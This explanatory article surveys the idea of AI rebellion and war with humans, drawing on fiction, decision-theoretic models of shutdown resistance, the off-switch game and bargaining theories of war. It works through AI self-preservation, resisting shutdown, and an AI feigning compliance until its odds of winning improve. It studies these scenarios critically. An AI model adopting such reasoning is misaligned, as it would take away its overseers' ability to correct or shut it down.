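# Robot rebellion against human law and the risk of war between humans and machines

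## What a war between humans and robots would be, and what it assumes

A war between humans and robots is a hypothetical catastrophe in which artificial agents reject human law, follow their own rules and openly fight people. The idea is older than the computer, and for most of its history it appeared mainly in novels and plays. Philosophers, security analysts and AI researchers now discuss it as a possible result of building machines that plan and act without supervision. They disagree about whether such a war could start, whether law would prevent it, whether people would lose before any fighting began, and whether the scenario distracts from more likely dangers.

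In this debate, "robot" covers software as well as machines with bodies. The American research organisation RAND ran a crisis exercise called Robot Insurgency, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*. The "robots" in the exercise were AI agents that had spread through the world's computer networks and controlled drones, water systems and power supplies.

An artificial agent is an AI system that pursues goals by taking actions over many steps, with or without a robot body. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most human work about as well as humans do. Smith and colleagues note that this definition is contested and that some people stress the ability to reach superhuman levels quickly. A superintelligence is far more capable than humans at almost everything. An AI is misaligned when its goals conflict with what its makers, or people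 in general, want.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, counts any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict fought for a goal as war. It helps to also require that both sides know they are fighting, because in some of the worst AI scenarios this never happens. Rebellion is an AI's deliberate refusal of human authority, which might involve only one system and hurt nobody. A takeover is AI gaining lasting control over humanity, with or without a war. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

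### What does not count as a robot war

People often confuse a robot rebellion with a malfunction. In *Sci-Fi AI*, Michael LaBossiere uses the term "bug apocalypse" for a large-scale malfunction in which bad code or a hack turns armed machines loose. He also cites Philip K. Dick's story "Second Variety", where United Nations soldiers wear identifying devices because their own killer robots would otherwise kill them as readily as the enemy. If a device fails and a robot shoots the soldier wearing it, the robot is not rebelling, because it has not refused anyone's authority.

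An AI is also not rebelling when a terrorist or a dictator uses it against his victims and it does as he wishes. The same is true of AI used in a war between states. LaBossiere thinks armed forces will feel pressure to adopt robotic weapons, since an aircraft without a cockpit can carry more fuel or bombs, and once one country has such weapons its rivals will want them too. Two armies equipped this way could wreck a continent while every machine obeyed orders. The war would become a rebellion only if the machines stopped obeying. LaBossiere imagines that this could happen if the AI systems of hostile countries cooperated to end war by ending humanity.

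In the last case, humanity loses control without a war because nobody resists the takeover. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes loss of control as most likely to emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social life, the economy and decisions. *The dangers of an AI takeover*, a light-hearted essay from the AI and Robot Law Research Centre in Würzburg, suggests that a superior AI might let people believe they had put down an uprising while it gradually steered them towards its own goals.

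These distinctions matter in practice. In RAND's exercise, participants playing senior members of the US National Security Council first faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. Smith and colleagues found that the participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A real rebellion could look like any of the alternatives in its first days.

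### Three ways of standing against the law

People commonly conflate three things when they talk about machines "defying" the law. A machine can break a rule while pursuing a task, like a courier who speeds to deliver on time without disputing the speed limit. It can deny that the rule binds it, like a man who ignores a draft notice from a state he does not recognise. Or it can replace the rule with another and follow that instead, like revolutionaries who set up their own courts.

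These can occur separately. An agent may deny a rule's authority but follow the rule for years out of prudence, or break rules habitually without ever having thought about authority. Observers can see rule-breaking, but the other two depend on the agent's reasons, which are much harder to establish. The war scenario requires a common cause as well as rule-breaking. A thousand agents that each cut corners on separate jobs are a serious nuisance, but they have no shared goal to fight for.

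Present law applies to an AI's makers and users. An AI is not a legal person, so it owes no legal duties, under the criminal code or otherwise, and a court cannot convict it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) lists California's Senate Bill 53 among recent legal frameworks relevant to loss of control, and that act places its duties on the companies that develop the models. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, a prosecutor would look for a person or a company to charge. So "an AI breaks human law" is shorthand for an AI doing what the law forbids people to do, or what its makers have a duty to prevent.

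The constraints that act directly on an AI are those its makers put into it or around it, such as training, instructions and technical barriers. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) contrasts a country's laws, which people can break, with the laws in the brain circuits of Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which the robots physically cannot break. Today's systems fall between the two, since training makes forbidden conduct rarer but not impossible.

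### Butler, Čapek and Asimov

Samuel Butler set out an early version of the idea in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" that he sent to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863. He argued that machines were evolving under human care and that people were creating their own successors. But he did not expect the machines to attack. People would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to people, and would probably live more comfortably than before. The machines would treat people kindly because they would need them for food, repair and reproduction. The only violence in the letter is the immediate "war to the death" that Butler urges people to wage against every machine. He adds that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun. He is proposing a preventive war, which one side starts because it expects to be weaker later. Osborne's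 *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* records that the argument reappeared in Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872).

Karel Čapek's play *R. U. R.* (1920) brought the word "robot" into English, from the Czech *robota*, forced work. Its robots are artificial living workers that a factory makes and sells by the thousand. In Čapek's English stage version (1923), American workers smash the robots, people arm the robots against the workers, and governments then turn them into soldiers. A newspaper reports that robot troops have killed more than 700,000 citizens of an occupied territory, apparently on their commander's orders, which makes this a human atrocity rather than a rebellion. The rebellion begins when Radius, a library robot, refuses to work and announces, "I don't want a master." It becomes a war when the robots organise and replace human law with their own.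 Their manifesto declares man "an outlaw in the universe" and orders robots to kill all people, spare the factories and railways, and go back to work.

The humans in Čapek's play try to save themselves in two ways. The factory's manager wants to build "National Robots" with different colours and languages, so that robots will hate one another instead of people. Later, under siege, the company's men agree to trade the secret formula for making robots, without which the robots will die out, for safe passage by sea. One of them suggests shelling the factory as soon as they are aboard. They can't make the trade because the manager's wife has already burnt the formula. A year later only one man is alive, a builder whom the robots spared because he works with his hands. Humanity was already dying out before the revolt, because births had stopped after robots made people superfluous.

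Clarke recounts that Asimov was tired of stories in which robots destroy their creator, and set out to write about robots as well-designed machines. His Three Laws of Robotics appeared together in the story "Runaround" (1942). A robot may not injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with either of the others. The plots come from gaps in the laws' wording. In one story that Clarke discusses, two robots conclude that they must obey whichever human is fittest by mind, character and knowledge. They then decide to disregard bodily form, and one recognises the other as the fitter "human", so people lose their authority under the laws without any change to the wording.

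Asimov later placed a "zeroth law" above the other three, under which a robot may not harm humanity or let humanity come to harm. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, he stated it in *Robots and Empire* (1985) but had implied it in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950). That story, as Deseret News (2026) summarises it, is set in 2052, when great computers run the world economy and have ended famine and unemployment. The computers seem to start making mistakes, but they are deliberately doing slight harm to a few individuals for the good of everyone. Each law gives way to the ones above it, so a robot under the zeroth law may, without hatred or grievance, disobey any order and injure any person if it judges that humanity's good requires it. In a later novel, one of Asimov's robots admits that they could never make this judgement in practice, because humanity is an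 abstraction.

An agent with its own rules is not necessarily dangerous. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes Caliban, the robot in Roger MacBride Allen's authorised sequels, who has no built-in laws and works out his own ethics.

### Six assumptions

The view that a war with AI is a serious danger depends on all six of the following assumptions, and people who hold rival views reject at least one of them.

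1. AIs have goals that conflict with ours. This does not require malice. Most goals are easier to reach for an agent that survives, has resources and is free from interference, a point that AI theorists call instrumental convergence. An AI with a harmless-sounding aim could therefore still have a reason to resist shutdown. Those who think robot rebellion is the wrong thing to fear attack the scenario here: they doubt that machines want anything in the sense the story needs, and some study the uprising story as a cultural fear. The AI and Robot Law Research Centre raises a similar doubt, since an AI lacks the needs that evolution gave humans and might never think of an uprising.

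2. They will break human law for those goals. The view that law and trade would keep the peace denies this. Its defenders can grant that AIs will be selfish and still expect them to keep the law, provided that the law gives them something worth keeping.

3. Enough of them act as one side under shared rules. Goldstein sets the bar fairly low. The AIs need only enough collective decision-making to compete with human states, and a single superintelligence, a swarm of identical copies or a union of different AIs could all meet it. Loosely coordinated guerrillas might be enough for a civil war. Critics reply that AIs with different makers and goals may be one another's rivals, which is what the manager in Čapek hoped to arrange.

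4. They are strong enough to fight but not to win at once. Goldstein confines his analysis to this wide middle range. Much weaker systems would pose little risk, and a vastly stronger one would have no more need of strategy than a person stepping on an anthill. People who believe that humans would lose without a war deny this assumption, either because a superintelligence would win before anyone could resist or because people will hand over control bit by bit. It can fail in the other direction too: the Würzburg essay points out that even the most lethal autonomous weapon needs someone to load a round or turn a key, much the kind of dependence that Butler described.

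5. No bargain is reached. War destroys things that both sides want, so there is normally a set of ways to divide the stakes that both would prefer to fighting, the bargaining range. Goldstein's model of war concerns the reasons why two sides may still miss it. One is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both prefer to war fails because one side cannot trust the other to keep it. The plan to take the robots' safe passage and then shell the factory shows why such distrust can be reasonable. The law-and-trade view denies this assumption as well, because it expects courts and contracts to make promises credible.

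6. The war grows until it threatens humanity's survival or its future. Someone could accept everything so far and still stop here. Goldstein notes that most wars and war casualties today come from civil wars, and he imagines an AI revolt in a weak state that ends with the founding of an AI state. That would be a momentous event, and probably a bloody one, but it would leave most of humanity alive and in charge of its own affairs.

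The scenario requires all six assumptions to hold, so it cannot be more likely than the least likely of them. But the assumptions are not independent. An AI whose goals clash badly with ours is both more likely to break the law and harder to bargain with, so multiplying six separate guesses would probably give too low a figure. Rejecting an assumption is also not always reassuring. Someone who rejects the second expects AIs to live peacefully under human law, but someone who rejects the fourth may think that people will lose control of the world without getting the chance to fight for it.

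## Why an AI might choose to fight

An AI might rebel because people have wronged it, or because it has worked out that people are an obstacle to one of its goals. Fiction has mostly used the first motive, while AI researchers mostly worry about the second, which doesn't require the AI to have feelings.

### Grievance

Radius, the robot in Čapek's play who refuses to have a master, is an early example of a machine with a grievance. LaBossiere thinks that a rebellion like his could be morally justified, and he sees a paradox in wanting to build such machines. Companies would like artificial workers as capable as people, but anything that capable would seem to deserve at least the moral standing of a person, and would probably realize this. Much of the commercial appeal comes from owning the workers because, he argues, firms might as well keep employing humans if they had to give the machines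 wages and time off.

LaBossiere considers two ways to prevent a rebellion. The first is to build in safeguards, or to design machines that feel no resentment and don't want to be free. But the safeguards might fail, and a machine that overcame them might resent people more for having imposed them. The second is to treat the machines well. Companies would still have reasons to employ robots on fair terms, for instance in places that would kill a human worker, but workers on fair terms sometimes rebel too. LaBossiere thinks a robot rebellion of any kind is far less likely than nuclear war or environmental collapse, but he gives no figures.

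Whether people can wrong a machine is an open question. Some philosophers think that only a being that can suffer has moral status, while others think that having its own goals and reasons might be enough, and there is no agreed test for suffering in a machine. The risk of war, though, depends less on whether a rebellion would be just than on how likely it is. A machine built to be content might never object, even if people wronged it for its whole existence. A machine that feels nothing might still act like a rebellious slave, because it learned its behaviour from human writing, which contains many slave revolts.

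### Calculation

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made an early and influential case for the second motive. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves unless their designers explicitly counteract the tendency. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, he gives the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. If it is switched off, it can't play, which by its own standard is almost the worst possible outcome, so it will try to stop anyone from unplugging it. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and take resources, because more computing power means more or better chess and its goal doesn't include avoiding harm to others.

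The argument assumes that the robot consistently chooses whatever best serves its goal. Omohundro expects this because inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. Rivals can exploit such flaws, and a machine that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove them. But this only shows what a self-improving system might become. An AI that answers one question and stops, or finishes a task in an afternoon, may have no goal that extends past its own shutdown.

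Calculation can also lead an AI to act as if it had a grievance. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, with the point that an agent in a conflict might deliberately give itself a taste for revenge. If its opponents can see that it values retaliation even when retaliating leaves it worse off, they have a reason not to harm it. LaBossiere describes a cruder version from fiction, in which a military AI decides that its creators are a threat and attacks in what it takes to be self-defence. He doubts that this is likely, especially when the creators have handed over much of their armed forces to the AI.

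Omohundro's lecture claims, without proof, that most goals lead to self-protection. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this claim for a simplified world called a Markov decision process. In this world, an agent moves between a finite number of states, always knows which one it is in, and collects a reward in each. The paper defines the agent's power in a state as, roughly, how well it could do from there on average across many possible sets of rewards.

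Turner and colleagues' proof compares the different ways of assigning the same rewards to an agent's possible outcomes. Suppose an agent can end up permanently in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off, and each state carries a different reward. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only a tenth of the possible assignments. In the other nine-tenths, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward does best by avoiding shutdown. They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. A dead player is stuck on the "game over" screen, while a living one can reach thousands of other situations, so staying alive is optimal for most sets of rewards, including those unrelated to the game's score.

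When Turner and colleagues prove that most rewards favour keeping options open, "most" means only that, among the ways of shuffling a given set of rewards among outcomes, at least as many favour that choice as oppose it. The theorems also count every shuffling equally, although designers choose rewards on purpose, and they apply to perfectly optimal agents, which real ones rarely are. An agent can keep its options open without attacking people, and Turner and colleagues say they do not yet understand when power-seeking in their sense takes power away from anyone else.

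### The price of peace

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, a preprint by Denis Saklakov (2026), examines when an AI would go as far as attacking people. The AI in its model earns a reward r at every time step while it runs. It discounts the future by a factor g, so a reward one step away is worth g times as much as the same reward now. At each step, people shut it down for good with probability p. The AI can comply, or it can confront people, taking a one-time loss of C to remove the risk of shutdown permanently.

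If it complies, it collects r now, then r at the next step if it is still running, and so on. The total is

r + g(1 − p)r + g²(1 − p)²r + … = r / (1 − g(1 − p)).

If it confronts people, it gives up the present step's reward and pays C, but then receives r at every later step without risk. That is worth

gr / (1 − g) − C.

Suppose an AI receives a reward of r = 1 per step, values each future step at g = 0.99 of the one before, and faces a p = 0.01 chance of being shut down at each step. People then have about a 63 per cent chance of shutting it down within a hundred steps. Compliance is worth about 50.25 to the AI and confrontation is worth 99 − C, where C is the reward it loses by fighting, so fighting is the better choice if C is below 48.75. The AI would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to remove the risk of shutdown. This choice doesn't depend on hostility towards people, and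 the AI would make the same one about a tree that posed the same risk, if it could cut the tree down.

Whether an AI benefits from confronting people depends heavily on its patience, g. When confrontation carries no penalty and the chance of shutdown at each step, p, is 0.01, only an AI with g above about 0.91 benefits. Saklakov finds that an AI with g = 0.5 would not confront people even if p were 0.5 and confrontation carried no penalty. The objection that AIs may lack long-term goals is therefore a serious one in this model, because an AI that cares only about the next few steps has little future to protect.

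Saklakov claims that almost any misaligned AI will have an incentive to confront people. He bases this on theorems by Turner and colleagues, but he takes their "most" to mean "almost all", which the theorems do not establish. The theorems also concern avoiding shutdown rather than confronting people, and an AI might avoid shutdown by working well and giving nobody a reason to switch it off. In Saklakov's model, good behaviour can't reduce the probability of shutdown, which is fixed whatever the AI does.

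His treatment of aligned AI doesn't settle much either. He represents an AI that shares human values as one for which C is enormous, then proves that such an AI never attacks. The result follows directly from the definition and leaves open whether anyone can train an AI to share human values.

### The odds of winning

The model's main weakness is that it assumes confrontation always succeeds. Saklakov says he does this to keep the analysis simple, but it leaves out the risk of defeat that an AI would normally face in a war.

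The following extension is not in Saklakov's paper. Suppose that the AI wins with probability q, gets nothing if it loses, and pays no other cost. Confrontation is then worth 99q instead of 99. With p = 0.01 the AI needs q above about 0.51, so it would fight at slightly better than even odds. The threshold changes sharply with the risk of shutdown:

| Chance of shutdown per step | Value of complying | Odds of victory the AI needs |
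|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | fighting never pays |
| 0.001 | 90.99 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 50.25 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 9.17 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

An AI that people almost never switch off has a lot to lose, so it will fight only if it is nearly certain of winning, but one that expects to be shut down after the present step has almost nothing to lose and will fight with about a one in a hundred chance of winning. People rely on the threat of shutdown to stay in control, and in this model the same threat gives the AI its reason to fight.

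The model suggests that frequent or arbitrary shutdowns have a downside if the AI plans ahead and cares about its own future. But it leaves out the benefits of shutdown, such as stopping an AI before it becomes strong enough to win, so it does not show that people should give up the off-switch.

Shulman (2010) argued in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that lowering an AI's odds of winning also weakens its motive to attack. In his account, an AI compares what it expects from cooperating with what it expects from attacking, counting both victory and defeat. If peace gives it 95 per cent of what victory would, and defeat gives it nothing, it gains by attacking only if its chance of winning is above 95 per cent. Shulman therefore suggests that if people cannot build reliably safe AIs, they could build ones whose demands take few resources to satisfy. They could also make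 credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets from cooperating and what it could seize.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends part of the case that AI agents would seek power, but says such arguments predict behaviour better when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An AI in Goldstein's middle range, which could fight but might lose, therefore has a weaker motive to fight than the all-powerful machine in many of the classic arguments.

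A weak AI might also wait. Saklakov's AI chooses between fighting at once and never fighting, though he notes that the analysis would become more complex if delay improved its chances. Suppose, again going beyond his paper, that an AI with g = 0.99 and p = 0.01 has a 40 per cent chance of winning now and will have a 90 per cent chance in ten steps. It would do better to comply for ten steps, behaving exactly like an AI that never meant to attack, and then attack. That plan is worth about 82, compared with 50.25 for complying for ever and 39.6 for attacking now.

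### Trust or pre-emption

People would also be making choices while an AI made this calculation, so Saklakov adds a game in which they either trust the AI or shut it down pre-emptively, while the AI either cooperates or fights. People do best when they trust an AI that cooperates and worst when they trust one that fights. If they shut down a cooperative AI, they lose its benefits and the AI gets zero. If both sides attack, both do badly. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, where attacking is each side's best move whatever the other does, because people would rather trust an AI they expected to cooperate.

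Under Saklakov's theorem, peace is unstable if the AI would gain or break even by fighting. The AI would exploit trust, so people strike first, and the AI expects this and fights. If the AI would lose by fighting, trust and cooperation form an equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

The argument shows that trust is unstable if an AI would gain by betraying people who trust it and they know this, but it does not show that the two sides will fight. Saklakov calls the AI's payoff when both sides attack "low", without saying whether it is above or below the zero that the AI gets from a quiet shutdown. If a losing fight is worse than a quiet shutdown, the AI would rather submit to a pre-emptive strike. People would then prefer to trust the submissive AI, but their trust would tempt it to attack, and so on, with neither side settling on one move. The theorem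 is also too strong in the borderline case where the AI neither gains nor loses by fighting. Cooperation is then as good as any other choice, so peace remains an equilibrium, though a fragile one.

Even when the AI would lose by fighting, the theorem shows only that peace is possible. People who wrongly expect an attack may strike first, so Saklakov concludes that an AI's good intentions have to be visible as well as real. In the theorem, he assumes that each side knows the other's incentives, but he also argues that checking an advanced AI's incentives could require more computation than anyone can do. He supports this with mathematical results about the hardest cases, which do not rule out useful tests in practice.

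A larger problem is the meaning of "trust". When Saklakov calculates whether the AI gains by fighting, he assumes that people shut it down with probability p at every step, even if they have chosen to trust it. If trust meant that they never shut it down, p would be zero. In the numerical example, compliance would then be worth 100 and victory at most 99, so the AI would have no reason to fight. The same conclusion holds however patient the AI is.

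This peace could still break down, because the model assumes that the AI can gain only safety from shutdown by winning. Omohundro's chess robot also wants more computers. If victory raised the AI's reward by a little over 1 per cent per step, a takeover with no losses and no risk of failure would again leave it better off, even with p at zero. The AI would also have to believe the promise, and by keeping it, people would give up the control they wanted to protect.

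### An AI that leaves the switch alone

In Saklakov's model, a shutdown is bad luck that occurs with a fixed probability, and the AI learns nothing from it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that wants to do what is good for a human, isn't sure what that is, and treats the human's hand on the switch as evidence. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

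Suppose the robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that its action is worth 10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth zero. If the human knows which case holds and chooses sensibly, waiting for her decision is worth 6, because she blocks the action whenever it would do harm. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off-switch working, even if nobody threatens it or trains it to be docile.

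The result weakens as the human becomes less reliable. If she makes the wrong choice 40 per cent of the time, waiting is worth only 2 and the robot might as well act. A robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by asking and loses whenever she wrongly stops it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the child an off-switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

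Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show that if the human chooses at random, waiting is never better than the best of the other two options. This is close to the situation of Saklakov's AI. The two models lead to opposite conclusions because they describe different agents. The robot in the off-switch game already aims to serve people and is unsure only about the details. A misaligned AI may learn from a shutdown attempt that people object to its plans, but it may have no reason to care. The off-switch game therefore shows that resistance to shutdown is not a necessary part of intelligence, but it does not show how to make a misaligned AI safe.

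An earlier, more direct attempt to solve the problem was less successful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that Soares and others tried to change an agent's goals so that it would accept shutdown but otherwise behave as before. At best, they could make the agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

### Scruples

An AI may see the advantage of taking over and still refuse. The philosopher David Thorstad points out that money would help him reach many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that showing power is useful to an agent does not show that the agent will pursue it. The case for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that many AIs would pursue power to the point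 of permanently disempowering humanity.

Training sometimes produces goals that nobody intended. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. In an environment full of keys, it kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. But he thinks such failures come mostly from very simple systems and fall far short of what a takeover would require. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

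The exchange is good evidence that a language model can recognise a monstrous reading of its instructions. It is weaker evidence of what the model would do if it had power, since, as Thorstad notes, a system that intended to disempower people would be unlikely to tell them. Experiments can test whether AIs accept shutdown when it conflicts with their task.

In Saklakov's terms, respect for the law is part of the cost of confrontation. An AI with patience g = 0.99 that faces a 1 per cent risk of shutdown will not fight if it is at least as averse to breaking the law as to losing 48.75 steps of reward. If its patience rises to g = 0.999, the threshold jumps to about 908, and an aversion that only just met the first threshold is too weak. Any aversion of fixed strength can fail in this way when an AI starts to plan further ahead. An AI that refuses to attack people whatever the reward would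 not have this weakness, so Thorstad's objection is much stronger if training can produce such firm prohibitions.

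## Why the two sides might fail to reach a bargain

An AI that would gain by fighting might gain more from a deal, because a war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) argues that the central puzzle about war is why wars keep happening even though everyone loses something by fighting.

In a July 2025 paper in *AI and Society*, Goldstein applies Fearon's answer to AI. He assumes that both sides pursue their goals rationally but argues that they could still go to war, because much of what keeps the peace between human states might be missing between people and machines.

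### The range of possible deals

In one of Fearon's examples, two people have $100 to divide. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

Goldstein uses a version in which war destroys a share d of whatever is at stake. If the whole stake is worth 1 and the AIs would win with probability p, war is worth p(1 − d) to the AIs and (1 − p)(1 − d) to humanity. The AIs will accept any share of at least p(1 − d), and humanity will concede up to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). With even odds and a war that destroys a fifth of the stake, the AIs will accept as little as 0.4 and humanity will concede up to 0.6. The gap between the two limits always equals d, because a deal saves what war would destroy.

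Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that in this model a side that knows the odds always does better to buy off a dissatisfied opponent than to fight, however much it must concede. Suppose the AIs control only a tenth of the world's resources but would have even odds in a war. They would rather fight than keep 0.1, so humanity has to give up a further 0.3 to satisfy them. Even after this huge concession, humanity keeps 0.6, whereas fighting would leave it with 0.4 on average. The AIs' dissatisfaction therefore can't explain a war without some further reason why the two sides fail to reach a deal.

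### Misjudging the odds

Bargaining can fail when the two sides disagree about who would win. Goldstein thinks AIs are unusually hard to assess as military opponents. Developers measure them with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, but nobody knows how to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory. The fighting might be over control of computer networks, where there is little past experience. Biological and chemical weapons may have no effect on software. Developers can't read an AI's plans from its inner workings, and it may behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike those of its training. It may also make decisions in nanoseconds, with effects on a war that are hard to predict.

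All this makes the odds uncertain, but two sides can be equally uncertain and still agree on them. Goldstein adds three reasons to expect disagreement. AIs and people may analyse the same evidence in different ways. People may be overconfident, because many doubt that an AI could ever be a real agent. And each side has a reason to bluff, and bluffing works better when the other side has little evidence to check the bluff against.

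How far apart do the estimates have to be? Goldstein does not work this out, but it follows from the model. Let a be the AIs' estimate of their own chance of winning, and h be humanity's estimate of the AIs' chance. The AIs demand at least a(1 − d), and humanity offers at most 1 − (1 − h)(1 − d). The demand exceeds the offer only if

a − h > d / (1 − d).

If war would destroy a fifth of the stake, disagreement rules out a deal only when the two sides' estimates of the AIs' chance of winning differ by more than 25 percentage points. Suppose the AIs put their chance at 60 per cent and people put it at 40. The AIs then want at least 48 per cent of the stake and people will concede up to 52, so a deal is possible. If people instead put the AIs' chance at 30 per cent, they will concede only 44 per cent of the stake, and no deal satisfies both sides. If both sides expect war to destroy half the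 stake or more, disagreement alone cannot rule out a bargain, because the estimates would have to differ by more than 100 percentage points. Disagreement is far more dangerous when both sides expect war to destroy little. If they expect it to destroy only 5 per cent of the stake, a difference of about 5 percentage points is enough to prevent a deal.

Goldstein's most extreme case is a leader who assumes that AIs will always be docile slaves, and so in effect puts humanity's chance of winning at 1. By the formula, even this leader should give up as much as 0.2 to avoid the damage, which would satisfy AIs that put their own chance at a quarter or less. Goldstein doubts that the model applies to such a leader, because it would not occur to the leader that one can bargain with an AI.

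Fearon's own paper contains an objection to part of this argument. On the standard definition of rationality, two rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate, so Goldstein's point about different ways of analysing evidence falls outside the rational model he sets out to use. The point may still be true, and Fearon finds it entirely plausible that limited reasoning causes wars. But an explanation that keeps both sides rational must give one side information the other lacks and a reason not to share it.

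Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more about their own reformed but untested army. They could not just tell the Russians this, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast and might have used any real proof to prepare a defence. An AI that had found a way into a country's electricity grid would have the same difficulty, because a demonstration would show engineers what to repair.

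In *Causes of War*, a survey of mathematical work on the subject, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) report that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when military strength is private information. A strong side will hold out for a larger share, so a weak side will pretend to be strong unless doing so carries some risk of war. Secrets about how much each side minds fighting are less of a problem, because if both sides know the odds of winning, a mediator can propose shares in proportion to strength, and both will accept.

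A side may also risk war when a safe deal is available. Suppose, in an example not taken from these papers, that war destroys a fifth of the stake and people make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. They think it 60 per cent likely that the AIs are weak, with a 0.3 chance of winning, and 40 per cent likely that they are strong, with a 0.5 chance. Weak AIs would accept 0.24, but strong ones need 0.4. If people offer 0.4, they keep 0.6 for certain. If they offer 0.24, they keep 0.76 when the AIs are weak and fight a war worth 0.4 to them when the AIs are strong. The low offer is therefore worth 0.616 on average, so rational people would make it, running a 40 per cent risk of war for an expected gain of 0.016. Their average estimate of the AIs' chance of winning, 0.38, is only 0.12 below what strong AIs know it to be. So even when the difference is smaller than 0.25 and a bargain is possible,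 the two sides may not reach one.

### When one side is growing stronger

Two sides that agree on their odds of winning a war can still fight if those odds are about to change. Goldstein argues that people can expect AIs to become much more powerful, and so can't trust them to keep to a bargain struck today. This gives people a motive for preventive war, which Butler urged in 1863. Fearon adds that the declining side can have this motive even if it doesn't fear a later attack, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

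Suppose the two sides divide a stake of 1 now and another stake of 1 later. A war now settles both rounds and destroys a fifth of each stake. Humanity would win that war with probability 0.8, so fighting now is worth 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.28 to it. To keep the peace, the AIs can offer humanity at most the whole stake of 1 in the first round. In the second round they are stronger and need to leave humanity only what it could get by fighting then. If humanity's chance of winning has fallen to 0.2, that is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.16 to humanity, which is less than the 1.28 it expects from fighting now.

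| Humanity's chance of winning in round two | War in round one | The most that peace can yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.28 | 1.16 |
| 0.35 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 0.4 | 1.28 | 1.32 |

In the first row, humanity attacks even though the AIs have offered it all of the first stake. The AIs would also promise better terms for the second round, but humanity knows they will have no reason to keep that promise when the time comes.

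The result depends on the table's assumption that the AIs dictate terms in the second round. If humanity made the final offer instead, it would give the AIs their war value of 0.64 and keep 0.36, so peace could yield 1.36 even after the fall to 0.2.

Whether war follows also depends on the number of rounds. Powell analyses a contest with endless rounds in which the declining side makes all the offers. If both sides are patient enough, war follows whenever the declining side's chance of winning drops by more than d/(1 − d), which is again 0.25 when war destroys a fifth. The fall from 0.8 to 0.4 does not cause war over two rounds but would over many, because one good round cannot make up for many poor ones. With five rounds, no discounting and humanity making the offers, war at the start is worth 3.2 to humanity and peace at most 3.08.

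History gives this argument some support. Fearon describes how German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but he doubts that it caused the war by itself. Goldstein also cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which aimed to prevent a shift in power.

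Goldstein gives three reasons to expect such shifts from AI. Developers have found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's accuracy and the data and computing power used to build it, so they have a financial reason to keep building larger models. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. And AIs may increasingly improve other AIs, so that each gain speeds up the next. Sudden jumps worry him most. He cites work by Fearon suggesting that rational sides may be able to keep bargaining through a gradual shift. He also cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that a fast shift leaves the declining side less time to arm, find allies or come to terms.

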